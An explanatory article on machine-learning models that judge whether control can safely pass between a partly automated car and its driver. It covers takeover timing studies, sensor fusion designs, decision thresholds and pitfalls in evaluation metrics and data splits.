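# Machine learning for judging when control can pass between an automated car and its driver

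## Why control changes hands, and what the model has to judge

A partly automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on some roads and in some conditions, and a person does the rest of the driving. Control therefore has to change hands during a trip, sometimes because the driver wants it to and sometimes because the car is approaching something its automation was not built to handle, such as a lane closure, faded lane markings or the end of the motorway. In a *takeover*, control passes from the automation to the driver, and in an *engagement* it passes from the driver to the automation.

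Takeovers are the riskier direction, because the driver may have been doing something else for the last twenty minutes. Researchers have trained models to judge whether a moment is suitable for a takeover, using data about the driver, such as where she is looking, and about the surrounding traffic. Papers differ on what the models are supposed to judge, so it helps to define that before asking how well they work.

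### Who watches the road

Most of the field uses the terms defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much for takeovers.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but under the standard the human is still the driver. She watches the road, catches whatever the system misses and takes over at once when necessary, whether or not a warning sounds.

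At Level 3, the automation does all of the driving within its "operational design domain", the conditions its designers built it for, such as dense motorway traffic. The person behind the wheel may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a *takeover request*. SAE International distinguishes this duty from monitoring by comparing the request to a fire alarm, which people notice without listening for it.

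A Level 4 car does not need anyone to respond to a request to take over. It may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take the wheel when the motorway ends, but if she is asleep, it will stop safely on its own.

The takeover problem is most serious at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching but remains the backup. A level describes what the manufacturer designed the car to do, and the driver's part is only an assumption. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the "fallback-ready user" under the standard. A model that reads the driver's state therefore has to judge whether the driver is actually ready to take over.

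### One takeover from start to finish

A Level 3 car is driving itself on a motorway while its driver plays a game on a tablet. The automation detects a situation ahead that it can't handle and issues a takeover request, usually a sound plus a symbol on the display. The *time budget* runs from the request until the automation stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. The *takeover time* runs from the request until the driver's first deliberate steering, pedal or button input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent.

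In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the steps between the request to take over and the driver having the car properly under control. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator showing a German autobahn. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. The table gives the times by which 90 percent of drivers had completed each step after a highly distracting drive.

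| Step after the takeover request | Time |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The order of the last two rows shows that many of these drivers switched the automation off first and checked the mirror several seconds later. Ideally, a driver would look up and work out what is going on before acting. At 120 km/h, the speed set for the automation in the simulator, a car covers about 130 metres in four seconds. A takeover time measured only up to the driver's first input therefore doesn't show that the driver understands the scene.

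*Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published by the UK government, divides a driver's understanding of the situation into perceiving what is around the car, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A glance at the mirror is, at best, evidence of perception. After regaining this understanding, the driver still has to stabilise the car by holding a steady lane position and speed. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish "sufficient" control, when the driver is physically able to drive, from "full" control, when the driver has also regained awareness of the situation. They note that most studies stop timing once the driver has sufficient control.

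The times in the table come from a simulator, and Kuehn and colleagues call them an approximation of the time needed in a real car. The participants also knew that the automation would stay on until they switched it off, so they may have felt less hurried. A person's takeover time can also vary with the time available. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which drivers with longer time budgets generally took longer to respond and drove better afterwards.

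That leaves the relation between the two clocks, which Liang and colleagues write as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input to understand the scene and carry out a manoeuvre. Experiments often give distracted drivers a budget of 7 seconds. Based on the table, that budget would leave the slowest of the Tetris players with no buffer.

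### Three questions that papers merge

Judging whether control can change hands involves three separate questions: whether the driver is ready, whether the traffic is demanding, and whether this driver can handle this traffic in the time available. A model can answer one of them very well without answering the others.

*Driver readiness* is the driver's present ability to resume driving, regardless of traffic. A cabin camera can supply much of the evidence for it. *Situation complexity* is how demanding the road and other road users would make the driving for anyone. Outward-facing sensors can estimate it without information about the driver. *Transfer suitability* is whether this driver can safely resume control in this traffic within the time available.

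An alert driver approaching a crowded junction scores highly on a readiness model because her eyes are up and her hands are near the wheel, but she may not have been following the traffic around her. Two cyclists are passing on the right, a van is turning across her path and a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. If the automation disengages three seconds before the junction, she has to make sense of all this while also getting the feel of the car.

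Another driver is reading email on his phone on an empty, straight road. Any readiness model should give him a low score. Yet if the automated stretch ends in forty seconds, he has time to put the phone away, look around, check his mirrors and take the wheel with nothing nearby to hit. This takeover may well be the safer of the two. If a lane closure were six seconds ahead instead, the takeover would be a bad one, even though his readiness and the number of cars around him would be the same.

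So there is no fixed exchange rate between readiness and complexity that settles the matter, because the available time enters as well. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) takes up an earlier proposal that captures this, which measures a driver's availability as a difference:

availability = time available − time needed for a safe takeover

The time needed depends on the driver and the traffic together. A positive result means that the driver has time to spare, and a negative one means that the request comes too late. The formula is a good first approximation to suitability, but it reduces everything to seconds, and a drunk driver is unsuitable even with a full minute to take over.

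Traffic also changes how the driver responds, so the two inputs are not independent. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density, so traffic affected takeover time more than the conversation did. I would not extend this to email, because a phone conversation leaves the eyes free.

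Drivers also varied a great deal, with standard deviations of around one second in most conditions, so the average is a poor predictor of any one driver's time.

City driving also makes the timing of a handover difficult. Otte, Staub and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cloud-based traffic data fusion for situation evaluation of handover scenarios* that an automated car in a city can quickly reach a situation it cannot handle, while a driver who has been reading email must orient herself before taking over. In their project, kantSaar, they therefore look for a good moment to hand over control before the situation turns critical. For the alert driver above, that might be the quiet street leading to the junction.

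### When the moment is wrong

Even when the model correctly judges that the moment is unsuitable for passing control, the car still has to do something, and every option carries its own risk.

An automated car can delay asking its driver to take over. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 system that relies on visible lane lines and meets a short stretch without them. The system continues for a while using a digital map or the car in front, and issues a request only if the lines stay hidden. Often the lines come back and the driver doesn't need to do anything. If they don't, the delay may have left the driver with less time to get ready.

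Earlier warnings work best when the limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, but they cannot help with a crash scene around the next bend. Liang and colleagues report from earlier work that a driver who is warned too early may see no reason for the request, treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. The point at which a warning comes too early probably varies between drivers. In another study that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers preferred having 45 seconds to take over rather than 15.

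Slowing down gives the driver more time to take over. A system limit 200 metres ahead is about 7 seconds away at 100 km/h and 12 seconds away at 60 km/h. The actual gain is smaller because the car covers part of that distance while braking. The traffic behind also has to slow down.

Some Level 3 cars can pull onto a hard shoulder and stop if one is free, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. Where there is no shoulder, the car may stop in its own lane with its hazard lamps on, which on a motorway leaves a stationary obstacle in the path of fast traffic.

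The risk of an unsuitable takeover must therefore be weighed against the alternatives. An immediate request to a poorly prepared driver may still be the least bad choice if a radar fails at speed in dense traffic with no shoulder. But if the automation can comfortably drive another five kilometres, even a slightly doubtful takeover is worth postponing. A model that outputs only "suitable" or "unsuitable" leaves this comparison to another part of the car's software. Regulations further limit the options for cars on sale.

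The level of automation also determines whether the car may delay when the driver asks for control. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to hand over control immediately, since the driver may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay, for example to finish a tight curve or leave a convoy of closely spaced vehicles.

### Giving the driving to the car

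In an engagement, the driver hands control to the automation, so the main question is whether the automation can handle the road ahead. At Levels 3 and 4, the system permits engagement only inside its operational design domain, and the driver decides whether to use it. Refusing an engagement usually does little harm, because the driver keeps driving.

The driver's state still matters when the car takes control, because she has a role afterwards. At Level 2 she has to keep supervising, and at Level 3 she has to be able to respond to a later request to take over. Engaging the automation can therefore be a mistake even if the transfer goes smoothly, for example if she plans to sleep for the next half hour.

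A camera signal showing that a driver is not ready to take over can occasionally be a reason for the car to take control, provided that the automation can cope without a human backup. Wintersberger and colleagues consider cases in which a car might do this unasked, such as when the driver is having a stroke or is dangerously tired, but they doubt that drivers would welcome such interventions.

There is less research on drivers handing control to the car than on the reverse. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* is one study that covers both. In it, 26 drivers resumed and relinquished control when the car prompted them, in conditions without urgency. Predicting that a driver *will* engage the automation is also different from judging that she *should*. Drivers engage it because they are bored or because they like it, and a model can learn those habits without learning anything about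 safety.

Researchers use "handover" for opposite directions of transfer, so scores for "handover prediction" in two papers may refer to opposite events. Wintersberger and colleagues use "handover" for the passage of control from car to driver and "handback" for the return. Otte and colleagues also use "handover" for car to driver. In the BATON benchmark, a shared set of data and tasks for comparing models, "handover" means the passage from driver to car.

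## How driver and traffic signals become one judgement

A cabin camera records where the driver is looking, and a radar measures the distance to the next car. Software has to estimate from both whether control can pass between the car and the driver, because neither sensor measures this. Engineers can build the software in several ways, and their choice affects what happens when a sensor fails and whether the model can learn that a glance at a phone matters more in dense traffic than on an empty road.

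### What the sensors supply

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 205 hours of everyday driving data from devices behind the windscreen that film the road and the driver and connect to the car's internal data network. The table lists the main data streams.

| Source | What it supplies | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin camera | Head pose, gaze, movement | 20 |
| Driver-monitoring software | Estimates of awareness, distraction and eye state | 20 |
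| Vehicle network | Speed, steering, pedals, state of the automation | 100 |
| Motion sensor | Acceleration and rotation | 100 |
| Road camera | Lanes, curves, traffic, the vehicle ahead | 20 |
| Forward radar | Distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead | 20 |
| Satellite positioning with a map | Road type, speed limit, nearby ramps and junctions | 10–20 |

The driver-monitoring software is itself a model that interprets the cabin video, so its mistakes carry over into any model that uses its output.

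Many designs reduce the cabin video to a few numbers per frame. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three cameras in a driving simulator. The front view gives head angles, the side view gives 34 coordinates for body joints and the positions of objects near the hands, and a view over the shoulder shows where each hand is relative to the steering wheel. Driver-Net outputs "ready" or "not ready" and uses no traffic data, so it estimates driver readiness, not transfer suitability.

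Gaze is a better indicator of attention than head pose, but it is harder for a camera to track. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks for sunglasses and uses head pose instead if it finds them. This keeps the system running, but head pose can miss a driver who is reading a phone in her lap with her head almost level.

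Some driver states barely show on camera, so researchers also measure the body directly. Skin conductance rises with sweating, heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies, and near-infrared light on the forehead gives an estimate of blood oxygen at the front of the brain. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) took all three measurements in a simulator while drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise.

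The results would be hard to turn into a readiness score. Drivers showed fewer skin-conductance responses during the two tasks than with no extra task, although one might expect mental effort to raise arousal. Heart-rate variability did not differ reliably between the conditions overall. Drivers also rated the memory exercise as less demanding than no extra task. It may have relieved the boredom of supervising the automation, but the experiment was not enough to establish this.

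BATON records traffic only in the view ahead, so a cyclist coming up beside the car would not appear in its data. Radio messages, which BATON does not include, could fill some of these gaps. Suitably equipped cars broadcast their position, speed and heading several times a second. A roadside unit can send the state of a traffic light, or the position of a pedestrian its camera has detected around a corner. However, bicycles and older cars usually send nothing, so a model must not treat a lack of messages as evidence that the road is empty.

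A map shows what lies beyond the range of any sensor, such as a motorway exit two kilometres ahead. Combined with the car's speed, it also gives the time left before a planned takeover.

### From data streams to features

The data streams arrive at different rates, so the software first has to align them in time. BATON's recording devices timestamp every reading using a common clock, and Wang and colleagues then resample the vehicle signals to 50 readings per second.

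In recorded data, the gap between two readings can be filled by drawing a straight line between them, but this uses the later reading, which a car on the road would not have yet. This is a small case of *leakage*, in which a model's inputs contain information that would be unavailable in real use. A live system has to use the latest reading it has received and keep track of how old it is. If a car travelling at 100 km/h sent a message 0.3 seconds ago, it has since moved about 8 metres.

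Exact timing seems to matter less for slow bodily signals. Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, combined cabin video with heart rate and skin conductance to judge whether a simulator scenario placed high or low demand on the driver. Their model scored 0.744 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. Shifting the bodily signals in time barely changed this score, to 0.743, although balanced accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Shuffling the signals between samples cut macro-F1 to 0.599.

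In the same study, predictions based only on which scenario the driver was in, without any sensor data, reached a macro-F1 of 0.737. Adding the model's scores raised it to 0.780, so the sensors contributed something, but much of the task amounted to recognising the scenario.

Once the streams share a clock, the software cuts them into short *windows*. BATON's windows last 5 seconds, and a new one can start every half second. A single frame would not be enough, because getting ready to take control takes time. Rezaei and Azarmi report that drivers typically need more than 1.6 seconds to adjust their posture, scan the scene and return their hands to the wheel.

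The next step is to summarise each window in *features*, numbers that a model can compare across windows. At 20 frames per second, a 5-second window of cabin video holds 100 frames. If the driver's eyes are on the road in 60 of them, her glance share is 0.6. On the traffic side, a common feature is the time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 40 metres ahead is 8 seconds away if the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives no useful time when the gap is constant or growing. Engineers can use the inverse of this time instead and set it to zero in those cases.

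An average over the window hides the order of events. Suppose one driver watches the road for three seconds and then picks up a phone, while another puts the phone down and then watches the road for three seconds. Both have the same glance share, but the driver who has just looked up is probably readier to take over. Wang and colleagues therefore compute seven numbers per vehicle signal in each window: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, first value, last value and slope. If computed for gaze, the last value and slope would distinguish these two drivers.

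### Trees, recurrent networks and transformers

A *decision tree* puts each window through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the time to collision is below 4 seconds, until it reaches a prediction. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data and features, which reduces the effect of any one tree's errors. *Boosted trees* are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The boosted-tree model in BATON can have up to 2,000 trees, but training stops early after 50 rounds without improvement on separate validation data.

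These models need features that summarise the window. A *recurrent network* can instead take the readings in order and update a memory after each one, so it can learn that looking up at the end of a window differs from looking up at the start. Driver-Net uses a recurrent network for each of its three sets of measurements (body, head and hands).

A *transformer* compares all the moments in a window with one another directly, through an operation called attention. For each item, such as one moment of cabin video, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then calculates

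attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values. Training adjusts the queries and keys so that useful items get large weights.

### Four ways to fuse the inputs

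Azimi and colleagues found signs that the harm from distraction depends on the traffic situation, in which case a model cannot simply add a penalty for distraction to a penalty for traffic. They measured how unevenly drivers braked after taking over, as the standard deviation of their deceleration. A conversation raised this figure from about 2.1 to 2.5 m/s² when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly, but lowered it from about 1.2 to 0.9 m/s² when the hazard was a stationary crash ahead. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, though the number of separate braking actions showed no such pattern. Overall, the type of hazard mattered more than the task.

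The simplest form of *fusion*, or combining data sources, puts the driver and traffic features in one table, with a row for each window, and trains a tree-based model on it. Trees can learn interactions between features without special design. For example, one split can separate dense from light traffic, and a further split on glance share can apply only in dense traffic. But the table holds only the features its designers chose to compute, and a glance share of 0.6 doesn't show whether the driver has noticed a van pulling out.

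If the radar fails, its columns in the table are empty. XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that Wang and colleagues used, learns at each split which branch should receive rows with a missing value. This helps only if the training data contained similar gaps. Many random-forest programs need a substitute value, and using the average following distance would be dangerous because it could hide a car just ahead.

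A more flexible design processes the driver data and the traffic data in separate networks and combines their outputs with attention. The driver's state can then determine how much weight each part of the traffic scene gets. With enough examples, such a model could learn that looking left is a problem when the van is coming from the right. Rezaei and Azarmi tried this method on data from inside the cabin, combining features of the raw video with measurements of the driver's pose. They compared it with placing the two sets of features end to end and with adding them.

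If an input stream is lost, a network trained only with every stream present may produce a confident but meaningless answer. A common remedy is *modality dropout*, which blanks out whole streams at random during training so that the network learns to work without them. Wang and colleagues tested a network trained this way by removing one stream at a time. Each time, its performance fell roughly half as much as a plain transformer's. The two networks also differed in structure, so modality dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

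Some designs keep the two sides apart until the end. One model scores the driver's readiness, another scores the complexity of the situation, and a formula combines them:

suitability score = a × readiness − b × complexity

Scoring the driver and the traffic separately, then adding the scores, is easy to inspect, and each model can be trained on separate data. If one model fails, its score is missing, so the car can detect the failure and switch to a stricter rule. However, a given drop in readiness lowers the total by the same amount in any traffic. Adding a term for readiness × complexity would fix that, but two summary scores still could not show that the driver is looking left while a van approaches from the right.

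Combining scores can still work reasonably well. Wang and colleagues merged the probabilities from several models, and the merged probabilities predicted engagements slightly better than boosted trees alone, and takeovers about equally well.

A *cascade* runs its tests in sequence and starts each one only if the previous test passed. The kantSaar project uses this approach. A car might first check that the traffic is calm and then that the driver is ready. If a camera fails, the readiness test cannot pass and the automation keeps control. This default is cautious, but it means a covered lens would block every planned takeover.

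A cascade with fixed thresholds cannot learn that distraction matters more in dense traffic. It would reject a driver reading email on an empty road even if he had forty seconds to prepare. Making the readiness threshold depend on the result of the traffic test would solve this. Each additional test also rejects some suitable moments. If two independent tests each pass 95 percent of suitable moments, only about 90 percent pass both.

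Qiu and colleagues use a cascade of models to handle uncertain classifications. A small network takes 3 milliseconds to classify the demand on the driver as high or low. A second model, which they call a gate, then estimates whether that classification is correct. It uses the network's confidence, the quality of the bodily signals, and whether the classification would change if the network used only video. If the classification seems unreliable, the system can withhold it and trigger a cautious response, or call a slower *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text.

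Without the gate, the network labelled 17.4 percent of the high-demand samples as low. With it, that share fell to 5.3 percent, but the system abstained on another 12.7 percent. These add up to 18.0 percent, so the gate did not help the system recognise more high-demand samples. In effect, it replaced undetected mistakes with abstentions, which are safer because the car can respond to them.

### Predicting how the driver will react to traffic

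All these designs judge the driver as she is now, but a takeover happens over the next few seconds, when the traffic may change what she does. In *Driver-WM*, Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes with a *world model*, a network that forecasts step by step how a situation will develop.

Driver-WM works with three-second clips of real driving, each reduced to ten frames. A vision-language model converts every frame from the cabin camera and the outside cameras into 2,048 numbers. From the first five frames, Driver-WM then predicts the driver's state in the other five. At each step it makes one prediction from the driver's current state and uses attention to produce a summary of the traffic that is relevant to her. It then mixes the two:

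next driver state = (1 − g) × prediction from the driver + g × traffic summary

The network computes g from the traffic at every step. g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 2,048 numbers, so traffic can affect some aspects of the driver's state strongly and others not at all. Other networks then turn the predicted state into 136 points on the driver's body and into labels for behaviour and emotion.

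Assuming that the driver would not move gave a smaller average error than Driver-WM, 53 pixels against 71, because drivers sit still most of the time. In the tenth of clips with the most movement, the two errors were almost equal, at 139 and 138 pixels. Driver-WM was more accurate by the last of the five predicted steps in those clips, with an error of 156 pixels against 179.

The benefit of the traffic data is less clear. When Chi and colleagues retrained the model without any view of the road, its average error hardly changed, and in the high-movement clips it fell slightly, to 137 pixels. The retrained model was worse at recognising emotions but slightly better at recognising behaviour. Removing the road data from the original model without retraining it moved its predictions by 13 pixels on average, though removing just one of the outside views moved them by less than half a pixel. So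 the model had come to depend on an input that did little for its predictions of posture, and such a model can get worse when a sensor fails even if it gained little from that sensor before.

Driver-WM forecasts the driver's posture and behaviour but does not predict whether a takeover will succeed. To predict that from these forecasts, a car would need another model that links posture and behaviour to how well the person drives after the takeover.

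### Proposals built on language models

A vision-language model could in principle combine driver and traffic signals in words, such as "the driver is looking at a phone while a van merges from the right." *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews several such proposals. One, MILD, links an understanding of the cabin and the road to the help the car offers. Another, SAFe-Copilot, mediates between the human's plan and the automation's.

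The components are not yet reliable. In *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found that they could not reliably describe fine-grained driver actions. Further training on detailed descriptions helped, and the improvement carried over to a second dataset. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025) describes a system that puts gaze shifts into words, for instance that the driver is probably watching a traffic signal. The researchers suggest using it to review events afterwards and did not test it in real time. According to *DSBench* (2025), most work on vision-language models for driving has focused on the scene outside the car and largely neglected the driver. On BATON, vision-language models without task-specific training were much worse at predicting transfers than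 models trained for that task.

Speed is another obstacle. The vision-language model that Qiu and colleagues tested took 8.6 seconds per sample, longer than the 7 seconds that experiments commonly allow for a takeover. It was also less accurate than their small network. Faster hardware and newer models would shorten the delay, but a model this slow could only help prepare a takeover well in advance.

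A car that can talk could also ask the driver whether he is ready. Feng gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." He may have understood the scene or may just be doing as he was told. A model trained on spontaneous glances could therefore overrate a glance that the car prompted. The question also takes up some of the driver's attention and the remaining time.

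### How high the probability has to be

However the model combines its inputs, suppose it produces p, the probability that the driver copes within the time budget. The car still needs a rule for acting on p. Declaring an unsuitable moment suitable is a *false positive* and might end in a crash. Needlessly withholding a takeover usually means the automation drives a little longer. Suppose a false positive carries a penalty of 50 and needless withholding a penalty of 1.

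A transfer goes wrong with probability 1 − p, and withholding is needless with probability p. So the expected costs are:

transfer: 50 × (1 − p)

withhold: 1 × p

If a bad takeover is 50 times as bad as a wasted opportunity to transfer control, transferring has the lower expected loss when 50 × (1 − p) is less than p, where p is the probability that the driver will cope. This means p must exceed 50/51, or about 0.980, so a model that is 95 percent sure the driver will cope should wait. No experiment can supply the ratio of 50 to 1. At 10 to 1, the threshold would fall to 10/11, or about 0.909.

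For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose for now that coping just means responding before the budget runs out. Takeover time follows a *log-normal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. The median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. This shape has a long tail of slow responses, as *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* reports for measured takeover times. The probability of a response in time is

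p = Φ((ln budget − ln median) / 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The last row of the table shows a distracted driver whose median is 4 seconds.

| Median takeover time | Time budget | p | Expected cost of transfer | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 8 s | 0.975 | 1.25 | 0.98 | Do not transfer |
| 3 s | 10 s | 0.992 | 0.40 | 0.99 | Transfer |
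| 4 s | 10 s | 0.967 | 1.67 | 0.97 | Do not transfer |

With a time budget of 8 seconds, more than twice the median response time, about one attentive driver in 40 would respond too late, which is too many to pass the threshold. With 10 seconds, the rate falls to about one in 125, which passes. Distraction adds one second to the median and raises the minimum budget from 8.4 seconds to 11.2, so 10 seconds is no longer enough.

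A driver can respond in time but so late that no takeover buffer is left. *Adaptive Time Budgets* found that a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds worked best in a simulator. In the example, adding a 5-second buffer raises the attentive driver's minimum budget from 8.4 to 13.4 seconds.

The rule also depends on p being accurate near the threshold, where the difference between 0.975 and 0.985 changes the decision. Qiu and colleagues choose their threshold by testing many on data held back from training, rather than relying on a theoretical one. They keep the one with the best overall result after applying separate penalties for missed high-demand cases, other errors, abstentions and delay.

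The threshold is lower if the only alternative to a takeover is to stop in a live motorway lane, because withholding control then does harm whether or not the driver would have coped. If that harm is scored at 10, transferring has the lower expected harm when 50 × (1 − p) is less than 10, so the threshold drops to 0.8. The car should now send a takeover request to the distracted driver with 10 seconds to respond, whom it should have left alone in the ordinary case.

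## How the models are tested and what the scores mean

Researchers test whether a model's probabilities can be trusted by comparing them with what was true at the time. This is difficult because no instrument records whether a moment was suitable for a takeover. Studies have used four stand-ins: a person's judgement, the driver's takeover time, the quality of their driving afterwards, and the fact that control changed hands.

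### What counts as the right answer

For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018), Deo and Trivedi asked five people to watch 30-second clips of drivers in a Tesla that was steering itself on California freeways. The raters scored each driver's readiness from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. One rarely gave more than a 3, while another mostly gave between 3 and 5. Their scores still tended to rise and fall together, so Deo and Trivedi rescaled them to remove the differences in strictness. After rescaling, reliability was 0.58 for a single rating and 0.87 for the average of five, where 1 is perfect.

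Averaged ratings are therefore fairly repeatable, but they may still be wrong. The raters saw the driver's body and feet but not the road, so they could judge only readiness. The study also did not compare their ratings with real takeovers. If all five raters overestimate how much holding a drink slows a driver, the model will learn the same mistake.

*Traffic Data Evaluation for Automated Driving Handover Scenarios* (Rykova, Golanov and colleagues, 2023) uses test drives recorded in Saarbrücken for the kantSaar project. The researchers used video from the driver's point of view to label each second "handover possible" or "handover not possible", judging the traffic situation but not the driver's state. The test car had no automation, so every handover was hypothetical.

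Measuring the takeover time avoids relying on opinion. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) sorted the times from a simulator experiment into three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer. The clock stopped when the driver pressed two buttons on the steering wheel, whether or not she had understood the scene. A driver who brakes hard before checking what is behind her can also have a short time.

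Takeover quality is a closer measure of suitability, but researchers have to decide what good driving looks like in each scenario. In DeepTake, drivers had to swerve around an obstacle on a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide. Moving sideways by 3.5 to 7 metres counted as high quality, 7 to 10 metres as medium, and less than 3.5 metres as low. A driver who stayed in her lane and stopped safely behind the obstacle would therefore have been rated low.

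Other studies use several measures. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) recorded the smallest time to collision and the hardest steering, braking and acceleration. It also asked drivers whether they had enough time, how risky the takeover felt and how satisfied they were. Drivers who checked their mirrors only briefly tended to be more satisfied, so I would not use satisfaction as a standard of safety.

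Even a good measure of takeover quality covers only what happened. A driver who changes lanes without looking may avoid a collision only because the next lane is empty, and a clumsy takeover may still have been better than stopping on the motorway. Quality also can't be measured for the moments when nobody took over.

The easiest standard to apply is whether a transfer occurred, because the car logs it automatically. Wang and colleagues use it in BATON. In 92.5 percent of BATON's takeovers, the driver braked, accelerated or steered just beforehand, so drivers mostly chose the moment themselves. The label is the same whether a driver took over because the automation was about to make a mistake or because she wanted to turn off for petrol. Many of the moments without a takeover would also have been suitable for one.

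### Why 80 percent accuracy can be worthless

Suppose 200 of 1,000 takeovers turn out badly. A program that always predicts "good" is right 800 times, so its accuracy is 80 percent, yet it finds none of the bad takeovers. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that has learned something. "Positive" means a good takeover, so a false positive is a bad takeover that the model predicted would be good.

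| | Always "good" | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Good takeovers called good | 800 | 700 |
| Good takeovers called bad | 0 | 100 |
| Bad takeovers called good | 200 | 70 |
| Bad takeovers called bad | 0 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% |
| Specificity | 0% | 65% |
| Recall | 100% | 87.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.889 | 0.892 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. *Specificity* is the share of bad takeovers that the model calls bad, here 130 out of 200. *Recall* is the share of good takeovers that it calls good, and *precision* is the share of takeovers it calls good that really are. F1 combines the last two:

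F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models in the two columns have nearly the same accuracy and F1, although one catches no bad takeovers and the other catches 130. If "positive" means a bad takeover instead, their F1 scores become 0 and 0.60. Before comparing F1 scores across papers, it helps to check which outcome each paper calls positive.

The same thing happens with real models. *Predicting takeover performance* describes a random forest with an accuracy of 84.3 percent and an F1 of only 64.0 percent. One of the random forests that Rykova and colleagues trained was 81.8 percent accurate. Of the 956 moments that people had labelled unsuitable, it classified 640 as unsuitable and 316 as suitable, a specificity of 67 percent, which the researchers considered unacceptably low.

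Precision also depends on how common bad takeovers are. Suppose the trained model in the table is applied to 1,000 takeovers, of which only 20 are bad. It still detects 13 of the bad takeovers (65 percent) and wrongly flags about 122 of the good ones (an eighth). Only about one in ten of its warnings is correct, compared with more than half before.

These scores all depend on the chosen threshold, whereas *AUPRC* summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of cases that are events, which in BATON's main test is 0.148 for engagements and 0.120 for takeovers. An AUPRC of 0.24 for takeovers would be about twice the guessing score in that test, but no better than guessing in a dataset where 24 percent of cases are events.

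Some papers report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing scores 0.5 no matter how rare the events are, so a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when events are rare.

Models that predict a number, such as takeover time, need a different score, usually the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the mistakes. Liang and colleagues' best takeover-time model was off by 0.88 seconds on average. This score counts overestimates and underestimates equally, even though predicting 3 seconds for a driver who needs 5 is dangerous and the opposite mistake only wastes some time.

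### How to split the data

Researchers test a model on data kept out of its training. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises matching the split between training and test data to the intended use. For a car on sale, that means testing on drivers, trips and roads that were not in the training data.

Assigning windows to training or testing at random is the simplest method and, for driving data, the most misleading. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) points out that two windows of length L that start s seconds apart share (L − s) / L of their data. Neighbouring 5-second windows in BATON can therefore share 90 percent of their data. A random split would put near copies of many test windows in the training set, and the model could score well by recognising the copies.

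Windows that don't overlap can cause the same problem if they are only a second apart, because the driver's posture, the light and the traffic hardly change in that time. The kantSaar snapshots are one second apart, and the raters marked the points where the label changed and gave every second in between the same label. If 70 percent of the seconds are chosen at random for training, about 91 percent of the test seconds have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, usually with the same label and a similar speed. Rykova and colleagues used 70/30 splits and do not describe keeping all the data from a drive in the same set, so their scores may be too high.

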